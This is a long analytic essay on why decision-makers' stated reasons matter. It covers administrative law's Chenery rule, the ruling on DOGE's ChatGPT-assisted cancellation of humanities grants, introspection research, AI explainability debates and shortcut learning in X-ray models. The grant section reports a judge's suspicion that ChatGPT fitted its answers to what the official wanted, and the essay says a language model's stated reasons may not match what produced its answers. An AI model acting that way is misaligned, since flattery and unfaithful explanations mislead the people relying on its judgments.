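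Under this test, a board that acted partly out of spite escapes liability completely if its other reason would have led it to the same decision. Congress thought this too lenient for discrimination at work and changed the law in 1991. An employee who proves that race or sex was a motivating factor now wins a finding of discrimination, and the employer can only limit the remedies by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway.

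### The case for relaxing Chenery

Employers can keep a decision by showing that they would have made it anyway, and it may seem odd that agencies can't. The strongest complaint about the Chenery rule is that it wastes time. The SEC took four years to reach the result it had started with. In "Chenery Revisited" (1969), the federal appeals judge Henry Friendly tried to work out when sending a case back is worthwhile. That same year, four Supreme Court justices declined to turn the review of agencies into what they called a game of ping-pong. Nicholas Bagley argued more broadly in "Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law" (2017) that courts are too quick to throw out agencies' decisions over errors that may have done no harm.

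The rule may also protect less than it seems to. An agency's staff lawyers often write its contemporaneous reasons with a future lawsuit in mind, so those reasons can be as strategic as anything its lawyers say in court. In the DACA case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that the rule should exclude arguments invented by lawyers, not an explanation from the secretary in charge. In his view, the Court was sending the case back to get reasons the department had already supplied.

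But sending a case back often changes the outcome. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found in a 1990 study that challengers won major changes in about 40% of the cases courts returned to agencies. The citizenship question never appeared on the 2020 census, and DACA outlasted the administration that tried to end it. Kevin Stack, in "The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery" (2007), defends the rule as a condition of the broad powers Congress gives agencies, since officials who may choose between policies should have to make the choice themselves and say why.

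A sensible compromise would be to excuse a late reason when the agency can show that the reason would have led to the same decision at the time. That would save some pointless repetition, but it would require courts to investigate what officials would have done, the sort of inquiry Morgan discourages.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. On 7 May 2026 the New York federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations were unlawful. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* describes in unusual detail how officials chose which grants to cancel.

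Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh made most of the decisions about which grants to cancel. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending. Both were in their twenties and had no experience in the humanities or in running grants. Trump had ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff had already rated the grants awarded under President Biden by how closely they seemed to involve DEI and related subjects. Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked as not applicable.

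Fox entered short descriptions of the grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt also told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and then explaining briefly. Fox didn't define DEI and admitted that he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh didn't read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a project to restore Albany's oldest surviving building from the Dutch colonial period, saying that it celebrated the period's architecture and culture. It also answered yes for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in Louisiana in 1873. Its stated reason was that the film "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights". The Albany rationale makes little sense on any definition of DEI. The Colfax rationale is easier to follow, but under it, a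 subject's connection with Black history is grounds for cancelling a grant. McMahon found hundreds of rationales that rested solely on race, sex or a similar characteristic.

Fox copied the answers into spreadsheets and sent them to Michael McDonald, the acting chairman of NEH, who didn't know they came from ChatGPT. McDonald wrote back that there was no justification for cancelling grants whose rationales showed no DEI component. But he added that the decision was up to DOGE, and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

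DOGE gave the people who lost their grants a different explanation. In one version of the termination letter, it told them that their grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and "materially fails to comply with the terms and conditions" of the agreement. It added that NEH was redirecting its money towards the President's agenda and cited an executive order about shrinking the bureaucracy, but didn't mention DEI. According to McMahon, nobody had found that particular recipients had broken their terms. The part about the President's agenda was closer to the truth, but so vague that it could have justified cancelling almost any grant. DOGE staff wrote the letters and sent them under McDonald's name, and he testified that he hadn't typed the signature.

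Unlike Ross, the officials made little effort to hide the reason from the wider public. In May 2025 DOGE announced on X that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes", and the government later accepted in court that it had ended grants because of their perceived relation to DEI. The letters look more like boilerplate than a planned pretext, but the effect on a recipient trying to challenge the decision was much the same.

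The details came out only after a court order. The government first produced 27 documents as its record of the decision, none of which showed how anyone had selected the grants. In December 2025 McMahon ordered it to hand over the rest, citing the rule against post-hoc reasons and the census case, and it produced about 3,700 more documents. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, one of the two joined lawsuits, she also overruled the government's objections to questioning the officials under oath. The plaintiffs therefore got the kind of testimony that the census challengers never got from Ross.

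### What the court decided

McMahon held that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants. She also held that the cancellations violated the guarantee of equal treatment, and that they violated freedom of speech because officials had targeted views they disliked and grants they associated with Biden. She didn't decide whether the cancellations also broke the Administrative Procedure Act, because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear those claims. The Chenery principle therefore wasn't the basis of the final ruling, though it had helped the plaintiffs get the evidence.

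On equal treatment, the government argued for rational-basis review and offered several purposes the cancellations might have served, including rewarding merit and reducing waste. McMahon applied strict scrutiny to the classifications by race, religion and national origin, and found no evidence that merit had played any meaningful role. Under rational-basis review, that lack of evidence wouldn't normally matter. But she thought the government would lose on that standard too, because a project's focus on Black or Jewish people has no bearing on whether it is wasteful.

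The government also opposed letting the grant recipients sue as a group, arguing that the court would have to examine each grant separately to see whether its DEI label was correct. McMahon replied that the label's accuracy was irrelevant because any grant with the label was marked for cancellation. She relied on *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which a New Jersey police department demoted a detective because his superiors thought he was supporting a candidate for mayor. He was only picking up a campaign sign for his mother. The Supreme Court held that he could still sue because his claim depended on the department's reason for demoting him, even though that reason was based on a mistake. Othello's false belief explains his actions in the same way.

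Finally, the government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the classifications. McMahon compared this to the excuse used by the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine, that the devil made her do it. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and decided what to look for, so ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and its classifications were the government's own. This seems right, because an official who tells an assistant to find grants about a disfavoured subject can't blame the assistant for finding them.

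The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, on 6 July 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in late August. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, told its members in July that the government had to comply with the ruling during the appeal and urged them to apply to have their grants restored.

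### Adopting a rationale without checking it

According to McMahon's ruling, the institution cancelled grants because officials perceived them as related to DEI, and a yes from ChatGPT was one way for a grant to get that label. This was enough to decide the case, whether or not anyone read the one-sentence rationale that followed the yes. McMahon found no evidence of "any meaningful review" of the rationales, which is slightly different from finding that nobody read them. Fox later defended some of them under oath. For example, he agreed that the Colfax documentary was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race." His testimony shows that he endorsed this reason when the lawyers asked him about it, but not that he had considered it before cancelling the grant.

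This answer is less helpful to the foundation restoring the house in Albany, which might want to know why its project counted as DEI. No official seems to have had a view on that. McMahon noticed that general words such as "history" and "culture" often led to a yes. She also suspected that ChatGPT was fitting its answers to what Fox wanted. Either could have caused the decision without being anyone's reason for it, like the dislikes that SmartCredit may have learned from its human assessors. ChatGPT's explanation doesn't settle the matter, because the reasons a language model gives may not match what produced its answer. Rerunning the prompt with slightly altered descriptions would be a better test, if the same version of the model were still available.

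The grant would probably have been ended even if ChatGPT had written only "yes", so its explanations had very little effect. They mainly gave McDonald something to object to, and DOGE ignored him. Even a "no" might not have saved the grant. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with a "clean slate", and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) overstates the role of ChatGPT's outputs when it describes them as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that officials had ended as DEI, and the lists also used the NEH staff's ratings.

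The government might therefore have argued that it would have cancelled many of these grants regardless of ChatGPT's output. This same-decision defence requires a lawful alternative reason, but McMahon held that cancelling grants because they came from the Biden administration, the government's other reason, was also unconstitutional.

Officials have long signed explanations that other people wrote. In 1936, in an earlier round of the stockyards dispute, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but allowed assistants to sift and summarise the evidence. An assistant's memo can become the official's own reason if the official considers and accepts it, and so could a generated rationale. But the rationale is operative only if a bad one could have changed the decision, so reading it isn't enough if the official would have signed anything. The government couldn't name a case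 in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale and spared the grant, which is good evidence that the rationales weren't operative.

A more careful agency could avoid most of DOGE's mistakes and still have the same problem. Its officials could decide which grants to cancel, then ask a language model to write a specific, lawful-sounding reason for each and send these with the cancellation letters. The reasons would be contemporaneous, so Chenery wouldn't exclude them, and many might be good enough to survive review. When people had to write 1,400 explanations themselves, someone might have noticed that there was no honest case against a particular grant, much as a judge may find that an opinion "won't write". Officials lose that check when a model does most of the writing.

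Ascher recommends that agencies use language models only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate the results. That would help if officials were willing to change their minds, but a court can't easily tell whether they really reviewed the results or just signed off on them. Prompts may be better evidence. Fox's prompt recorded what he was looking for more plainly than officials' memos usually do, and Ascher notes that such direct evidence of discrimination is extremely rare in constitutional cases. This evidence is available only if someone keeps it, and some of the messages Fox and Cavanaugh sent on Signal, a messaging app, were deleted automatically. McMahon didn't penalise the government for this, partly because the plaintiffs had won without the missing messages.

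## People explaining their own choices

When a court lets lawyers question an official under oath, it assumes that an honest official can say what led to the decision. Davidson's example of a poisoner who may be mistaken about his own motive suggests otherwise, though the case is invented. Psychologists have tested how well real people explain their choices, and some philosophers conclude from the results that we ask too much of machines.

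### Stockings and photographs

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe a study presented as a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected the choice, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance that suggested they found the question strange.

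In another of their studies, students memorised pairs of words and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Learning "ocean-moon" made them more likely to say Tide. Across eight cues of this kind, the frequency of the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the word pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their choices. They said things like "My mother uses Tide", or said they liked the box.

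Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly explain their choices with everyday theories about what causes such choices, and that an onlooker could explain them about as well. They admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. But the two researchers were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an influence. They found the effect of a garment's position by accident, after failing to influence choices with the garments' smell.

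Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, repeat a 1978 objection to the stocking study. If the shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the one before, they would have chosen the last pair because the stockings were identical. They would have been judging quality, as they said, and position would have mattered only because it set the order in which they looked. Newell and Shanks compare them to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself.

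If this is right, a shopper who mentions quality is giving her true motivating reason, even though, like Othello's, it rests on a false belief. But quality can't explain why she chose that pair and not the identical one beside it. This could matter a lot to someone who isn't chosen. Suppose a panel interviews four equally good candidates and prefers the last because of the order. The panel may sincerely tell the first candidate that someone else gave better answers, and she would never learn that she lost because she went first.

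Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that couldn't have been the real ones. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. The analysis excluded two people who noticed the trick because the experimenter performed it badly. The others noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when suspicions they reported afterwards are included.

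Most people explained a choice they hadn't made. Some explanations cited a feature that only the swapped face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations, such as "a nice face", could have applied to either photograph. A few clearly described the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Independent raters found that people explained the swapped photographs with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real choices.

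Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, people may be making up their ordinary explanations too. The experiment doesn't establish this, because nobody asked the participants for their reasons before the swap. They may have known why they liked the first face and then invented a reason to fit the photograph they were holding.

### How far the results generalise

Later experiments found the same effect, called choice blindness, in choices that didn't involve faces. In a 2010 study by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and their colleagues, supermarket customers chose between jams or teas and detected no more than a third of the swaps. In a 2012 study, the group secretly reversed people's answers to a survey of moral opinions. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said. Owen McLaughlin and Jason Somerville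 found similar results with pension choices in 2013. In *The right face at the wrong place* (2024), Vogel, Hall and colleagues found the opposite mistake. People confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted because they had reached it through an incorrect action.

But these experiments depend on deceiving people who have no reason to be suspicious. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been asked to look for them. Forgetting which face you chose is also different from being wrong about why you chose it.

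People explain their choices much more accurately when researchers don't trick them. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. In the main task, participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine features, and then rated how much each feature had counted. The researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best fitted each person's choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 is a perfect match. About half the people choosing homes used only one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the averages only slightly. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice and were paid for accuracy, which counts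 against Nisbett and Wilson's claim about onlookers.

Other results are less encouraging. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* applied a similar method to parents choosing schools. About 16% of their choices would have been different if they had used the weights they reported. Newell and Shanks describe a 1972 study of 13 professional stockbrokers whose stated weights correlated at only 0.34 with the weights implied by their stock selections. They suggest that experts in such studies may confuse a factor's general importance with how much they relied on it. In this report's terms, the experts would be giving justifying reasons when asked for operative ones. When a later study asked people after each prediction what they had relied on, their answers matched their behaviour well. This gives some support to the courts' preference for reasons given at the time.

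An honest loan officer can therefore probably say roughly how much income and debt affected a decision. But Morris and colleagues listed the features for their participants, so their results don't show whether people notice unlisted influences, such as an applicant's accent. The judges who seemed to respond to a defendant's character wrote only about the law, which suggests that people often don't notice such influences.

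### The double-standard argument

In 2018 a committee of the UK's House of Lords recommended against using any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) object that nobody holds people to this standard. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence and say which mattered most, but can't describe how their brain arrived at those weights. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates the argument as two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if they are, demanding more transparency from them is a mistake.

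Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation but think the explanation should take the form we accept from people. We normally explain actions through practical reason, by citing beliefs and aims. In their example, Mary stays home on Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving to buy a home. A description of billions of neurons would be useless to her friends. Similarly, a car insurer could tell a driver which factors raised her predicted risk, or that she would have got the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. They think this should be enough, and that how much transparency we demand should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.

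The example of Mary doesn't show that a justification is enough. Saving money is supposed to be the reason she stayed in. If she was avoiding an old boyfriend, the story about her budget is false, even though it is easy to understand and would justify a night at home. The loan officer's grudge is just as easy to understand as the applicant's debt ratio. Zerilli and colleagues therefore have a good argument against demanding every technical detail, but not against demanding a true explanation, which can be short. People often get their reasons wrong, but that isn't a reason to stop asking for the right ones. In the census case, the Supreme Court treated a false reason as grounds for sending the decision back.

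Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in "Algorithmic and Human Decision Making" (2022). Like Zerilli and colleagues, they think decisions should be as transparent as they can reasonably be made. But engineers can inspect and change a program's design far more easily than anyone can inspect or change a judge's brain, so programs can reasonably be made more transparent. Designers are also more responsible for what their programs do than for what other people do.

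Their main example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed off Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. Described in terms of beliefs and aims, the plane's stability software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. This description leaves out that the software relied heavily on a single sensor and that the sensor was faulty, which engineers needed to know to prevent another crash.

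Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some models have no beliefs or aims that we could report. They imagine a network that recognises dogs partly by raising the value of one pixel to the seventh power, dividing by the cube of another, and multiplying the result by further pixel values. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to that quantity. A second program might produce a readable approximation, but we couldn't be sure that it accurately described what the network was doing.

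These arguments make a stronger case for what engineers and auditors should be able to demand than for what a customer should get. Lucie already had SmartCredit's entire design, and it didn't help her. If the network's calculations don't correspond to anything she would recognise as a reason, a more detailed letter won't help her much either.

### Reasons as commitments

Hill rejects the argument's second premise. He argues that even if people and machines are equally opaque, they are opaque in different ways, and that this difference may be what worries us. The philosopher Uwe Peters had already described one such difference in "Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons" (2022).

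Peters starts from the idea that people who state a reason also make a commitment. Suppose a manager says she rejected a job applicant for lack of experience, and then hires someone equally inexperienced the next day. Her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent, not just conclude that experience matters to her on some days and not on others. As people grow up, they learn to avoid this kind of criticism by making their behaviour fit what they have said, a process some philosophers call mindshaping.

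Suppose the manager was wrong about her reason and actually rejected the applicant because of his accent. Because she cited his lack of experience, she will tend to give experience more weight when judging the next applicant. Her statement can't change why she rejected the first one, but it can become a true description of how she makes decisions. Schauer argued that giving a reason commits the speaker to a rule, and Peters adds a psychological account of why people might keep to it.

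Peters finds evidence for this in later choice-blindness experiments. When people saw the same pairs of faces again, they tended to choose the face they had wrongly explained choosing over the one they had originally preferred. In another study, researchers misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many accepted the false rating as their own, and their attitudes were still different a week later, especially if they had given reasons for the rating.

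A separate program usually explains an opaque model by studying its outputs and producing a simpler account of them, which has no effect on the model. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and an explanation program that attributes its predictions to age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. A person who gave age as the reason would feel some pressure to start using it, but the model will go on using ethnicity until a programmer notices the mistake. Letting the explanation control the model would solve this, but the simpler account would then determine the decisions, and there would be little point in having the opaque model.

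Peters concludes only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a model's. He also warns that human-style explanations may mislead people into trusting a model to stick to its stated reasons, as they would trust a person.

The experiments support only part of this argument, because they show that people stick to a choice or an opinion after defending it, but not that they apply the reason they gave to new cases. Someone who says she chose a face for its dark hair may choose the same face again without preferring dark hair in general. People also rarely accuse each other of inconsistency, which Peters takes as a sign that they mostly live up to their stated reasons. But people can only make this accusation if they can compare decisions. The man the loan officer refused, for example, had no way of knowing that the officer had approved three people with similar debts.

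Commitment to a stated reason can also have unwelcome results. If the officer did feel bound by his letter, he would start rejecting everyone with debts as high as his old enemy's. His decisions would be more predictable, but later applicants would be refused loans because he had once needed a cover story.

### Can a model be bound by its reasons?

Peters said only that separate explanation programs can't currently regulate the models they explain. A language model can produce both the decision and the reasons for it. Within a conversation, what it has already written is part of the input for what it writes next, so a stated reason can affect later answers. A new conversation normally starts without that reason, but a bank could save the model's reasons and include them with every new application, along with an instruction to follow them. The reasons could then influence later decisions,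 though the model might not follow the instruction, much as GPT-4o seemed to ignore Posner and Saran's instruction to take sympathy into account.

Training can strengthen the connection. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a language model that says sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, but also says that penguins can't. They trained a model on examples in which the explanations were consistent with the answers to related questions. Relative to its starting level, the model's consistency improved by 10% on the datasets used in training and by 4.5% on others. So Peters's contrast between people and machines isn't permanent, though improvements of this size are far from guaranteeing that a model's explanations will fit its other answers.

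Training for consistency could also teach a model to give reasons too vague to conflict with anything. People give such reasons too, as in DOGE's termination letters. A useful test would therefore check whether someone who reads the stated reason can predict the model's decisions in new cases.

The bank can also commit itself to the reasons it gives, even if its model can't. It could let SmartCredit refuse an applicant only if it would also refuse everyone else to whom the stated reason applies. Some refusals would fail this check, much as some judges' opinions "won't write". The bank would probably lose some accuracy, because it would have to approve some applicants whom the network had correctly marked as bad risks.

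None of this would correct an explanation the bank had already given. Suppose the bank's letter tells Lucie that she was refused the mortgage because of her late card payments, and the bank then retrains SmartCredit to treat late payments as the letter describes. Later applicants could rely on that explanation. But if the original network had marked Lucie down for following French film fans, her letter would still be wrong.

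## Chest X-ray models that were right for the wrong reason

Nobody can check whether Lucie would have repaid her mortgage, because the bank never lent her the money. Diagnoses are easier to check, since a patient either has pneumonia or doesn't. Researchers can establish that a model is usually correct, and then test separately what its answers depend on. Some models that scored well at reading chest X-rays depended partly on which hospital had taken the image.

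### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested it on new X-rays from both places and from hospitals in Indiana. They measured its AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but 0.815 on those from Indiana.

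Even the first figure overstated how well the network detected pneumonia. The network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's, so recognising the hospital helped greatly. Ranking patients only by hospital, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gives an AUC of 0.861.

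The researchers trained a network only to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

That showed that information about the hospital was available, not that the pneumonia network used it. To test this, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which 5% of patients had pneumonia and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on the original hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When almost all the cases came from Mount Sinai, its score rose to 0.899 on the original hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because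 only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using information about the hospital.

This is called shortcut learning. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines it as exploiting correlations that are predictive in the training data but not causally related to the task.

### A model that reads only the label

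An invented example shows how a shortcut can pass an accuracy test. Hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, one per patient. At A, 900 of the patients have pneumonia, and at B only 100 do. One model, the label reader, answers "pneumonia" for every X-ray from A and "healthy" for every X-ray from B. Another, the lung reader, examines the lungs and correctly classifies 85% of both sick and healthy patients. Hospital A then opens a walk-in clinic, and the share of its patients with pneumonia falls to 100 in every 1,000.

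| | Pneumonia cases at A and B | Label reader correct | Lung reader correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the clinic opens | 900 and 100 | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) | 1,700 of 2,000 (85%) |
| After the clinic opens | 100 and 100 | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,700 of 2,000 (85%) |

A developer who compared the two models before the change would have picked the label reader. After the change, that model would have classified 900 healthy people at A as having pneumonia. Even before the change, it missed every sick patient at B.

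Suppose a patient at A has pneumonia, with a clear shadow on the lung. Both models give the correct answer, and the shadow justifies it in both cases. This patient's result doesn't show which model produced it.

### COVID-19 and newer models

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers quickly built models to detect the disease from chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington examined several of them. The university's Allen School (2021) reported that the models relied on shortcuts, such as text markers on the images and the way patients were positioned, instead of signs of disease. The models did much worse at new hospitals. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, the team found the shortcuts using explanation methods and networks that generate altered images.

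A shortcut can be real evidence. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI*, DeGrave gives the example of a model that infers from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and therefore more likely to have COVID-19. He calls this "not wrong per se", but unexpected and not transparent. A doctor already knows the patient's age and orders an X-ray to learn something else. If she doesn't know that age has raised the model's score, she may count age twice.

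The data were partly at fault. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast alone could separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists. Three collections curated by medical professionals had no such shortcuts.

Those networks are now old, but the problem persists. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) studies shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model that links medical images with text. It also cites tests on four large X-ray collections, in which the choice of data mattered more than the network design and no design performed consistently on images from a new source.

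*RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds a single abnormality to a real X-ray so researchers can check whether a model's other diagnoses change when they shouldn't. Training a model on these altered images removed most of its shortcuts, although it still diagnosed pneumonia too often when the program had added a lung mass. The training also created a new shortcut. Because the program added only one abnormality at a time, the model tended to miss one condition when another was present.

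*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, warns against assuming that a model relies on information about the hospital or scanner just because it contains that information. To test whether the model relies on it, researchers have to change the suspected cue, keep the medical content the same, and see whether the prediction changes.

### Kant's shopkeeper

Philosophers distinguish between acting for a reason and merely acting in accordance with it. The standard example comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), in a passage reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty*. A shopkeeper ought not to overcharge an inexperienced customer, and a prudent one charges everybody the same price because it is good for business. His action accords with duty but isn't motivated by it, and Kant denies that it expresses a good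 will.

In the garden-wall case, the applicant's debts were a good reason to refuse the loan, but they were not why the loan officer refused it. Similarly, the shadow on the patient's lung supports the label-reading model's correct answer, but the model did not reach that answer because of the shadow.

Kant was interested in how much moral credit the shopkeeper deserves, which nobody needs to decide for an X-ray model. But the shopkeeper's motive also matters to his customers, because he is honest only as long as it pays. If tourists never come back and never compare prices, he has no business reason to treat them fairly. Similarly, the label reader is accurate only as long as hospital A is full of pneumonia patients.

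### Causes that work in the wrong way

Davidson's requirement that a reason must cause the action rules out the shopkeeper's duty and the applicant's debts. But a reason can cause an action without being the reason for it. Davidson gave the example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his hands to slip, but he didn't let go for that reason, or even intentionally.

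Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Blake-Turner gives a more ordinary pair of cases in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*. Aidan writes a scathing email and sends it because it will feel good. Diana also writes one but doesn't mean to send it. The thought of how good sending it would feel makes her finger tremble, and she clicks the button by accident.

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues warn that a model may learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. The collapsed lung then causes the model's correct answer, but only by leading a doctor to insert the drain. The model's method therefore works only for patients a doctor has already diagnosed. Someone who arrives at an emergency department with an untreated collapsed lung has no drain, so the model may miss the collapse in a patient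 who still needs a diagnosis.

One popular solution appeals to dispositions, meaning how something tends to behave in different circumstances. On this account, people act on a consideration when their action manifests a disposition to treat it as a reason. Blake-Turner explains that someone with this disposition will tend to cite the consideration if asked, and to stop if they learn that it is false or doesn't support the action. If Aidan had realised that the email would only make him feel worse, he would probably not have sent it. Discovering the same thing a moment too late would not have steadied Diana's finger. Other philosophers similarly require the action to be sensitive to changes in the situation. The climber's hands would still have slipped if a safety latch had been holding the other man.

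Critics object that this may only restate the problem. If a demon zaps a fragile vase as it hits the floor, the vase shatters as a fragile vase would, but not because it is fragile. We still need to explain how manifesting a disposition differs from merely behaving as if one did, and that looks a lot like the difference between acting for a reason and acting in accordance with it. Defenders reply that the distinction is at least general, since it applies to vases as well as people. Another objection is that dispositions might identify a person's reason without any appeal to causation, in which case Davidson's theory would explain less.

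The account suggests a good test for the collapsed-lung model. Researchers can edit an image to remove the drain while leaving the lung collapsed, and then edit the original to make the lung look normal while leaving the drain. A model that responds to the collapse should change its answer only in the second case. A model that passes might still be using another shortcut that the researchers hadn't thought to test.

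### Can a model act for a reason?

Even if the chest X-ray model passes every such test, whether it diagnoses pneumonia for the right reason depends on what acting for a reason requires.

On the most widespread theory, acting for a reason requires attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an intentional action as one caused in the right way by mental states such as desires and intentions. A chest X-ray model doesn't seem to want or intend to diagnose anyone. If attitudes are necessary, it doesn't give even its best answers for reasons, and it is more like a thermometer. We can ask whether a thermometer went up because of the patient's temperature or because someone left it on a radiator, but this is a question about causes and reliability. The reasons belong to the people involved, and a radiologist who relies on the model needs grounds for thinking it tracks disease in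 patients like the one being diagnosed.

A more permissive view is that the right kind of sensitivity is enough for having a reason. Some philosophers who reject the causal theory identify a person's reason by asking what they would have done if things had been different. Suppose Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. Health was her reason if she would have eaten it even if it hadn't been delicious, but not if it hadn't been healthy. These philosophers think that what an agent would have done depends on the agent's purposes, so they needn't accept that a network has reasons. But if the pattern alone is enough, the lung reader has a reason, because it would have given the same answer whichever hospital took the X-ray, but not if the lung had been clear.

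Blake-Turner's version of the dispositional account requires more than this. An ordinary X-ray network responds to shadows, but it can't cite a shadow when asked, or withdraw its diagnosis when a doctor challenges the evidence, for example by explaining that the shadow is a fold in the patient's gown.

If only agents with attitudes have reasons, a hospital can't defend a correct diagnosis by citing the model's reasons, and must give its own for trusting the model. If sensitivity is enough to have reasons, the hospital can say that the model gave its answer because of the shadow, provided this is true. Under both views the hospital needs evidence from varied cases, because the model that reads the label would have given this patient the same diagnosis.

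### Do language models respond to moral reasons?

Language models come closer to the fuller dispositional account, since they can state a reason and change their answer when someone challenges it. But their training data includes a huge amount of moral argument, and they might imitate it without being guided by it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the "facsimile problem", a term from a 2026 *Nature* paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities.

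The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote that paper, explained its central distinction to the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Moral performance means producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The proposed test for competence is to vary the details of a case. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer because of the party but not because of the day. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but says future ones might be.

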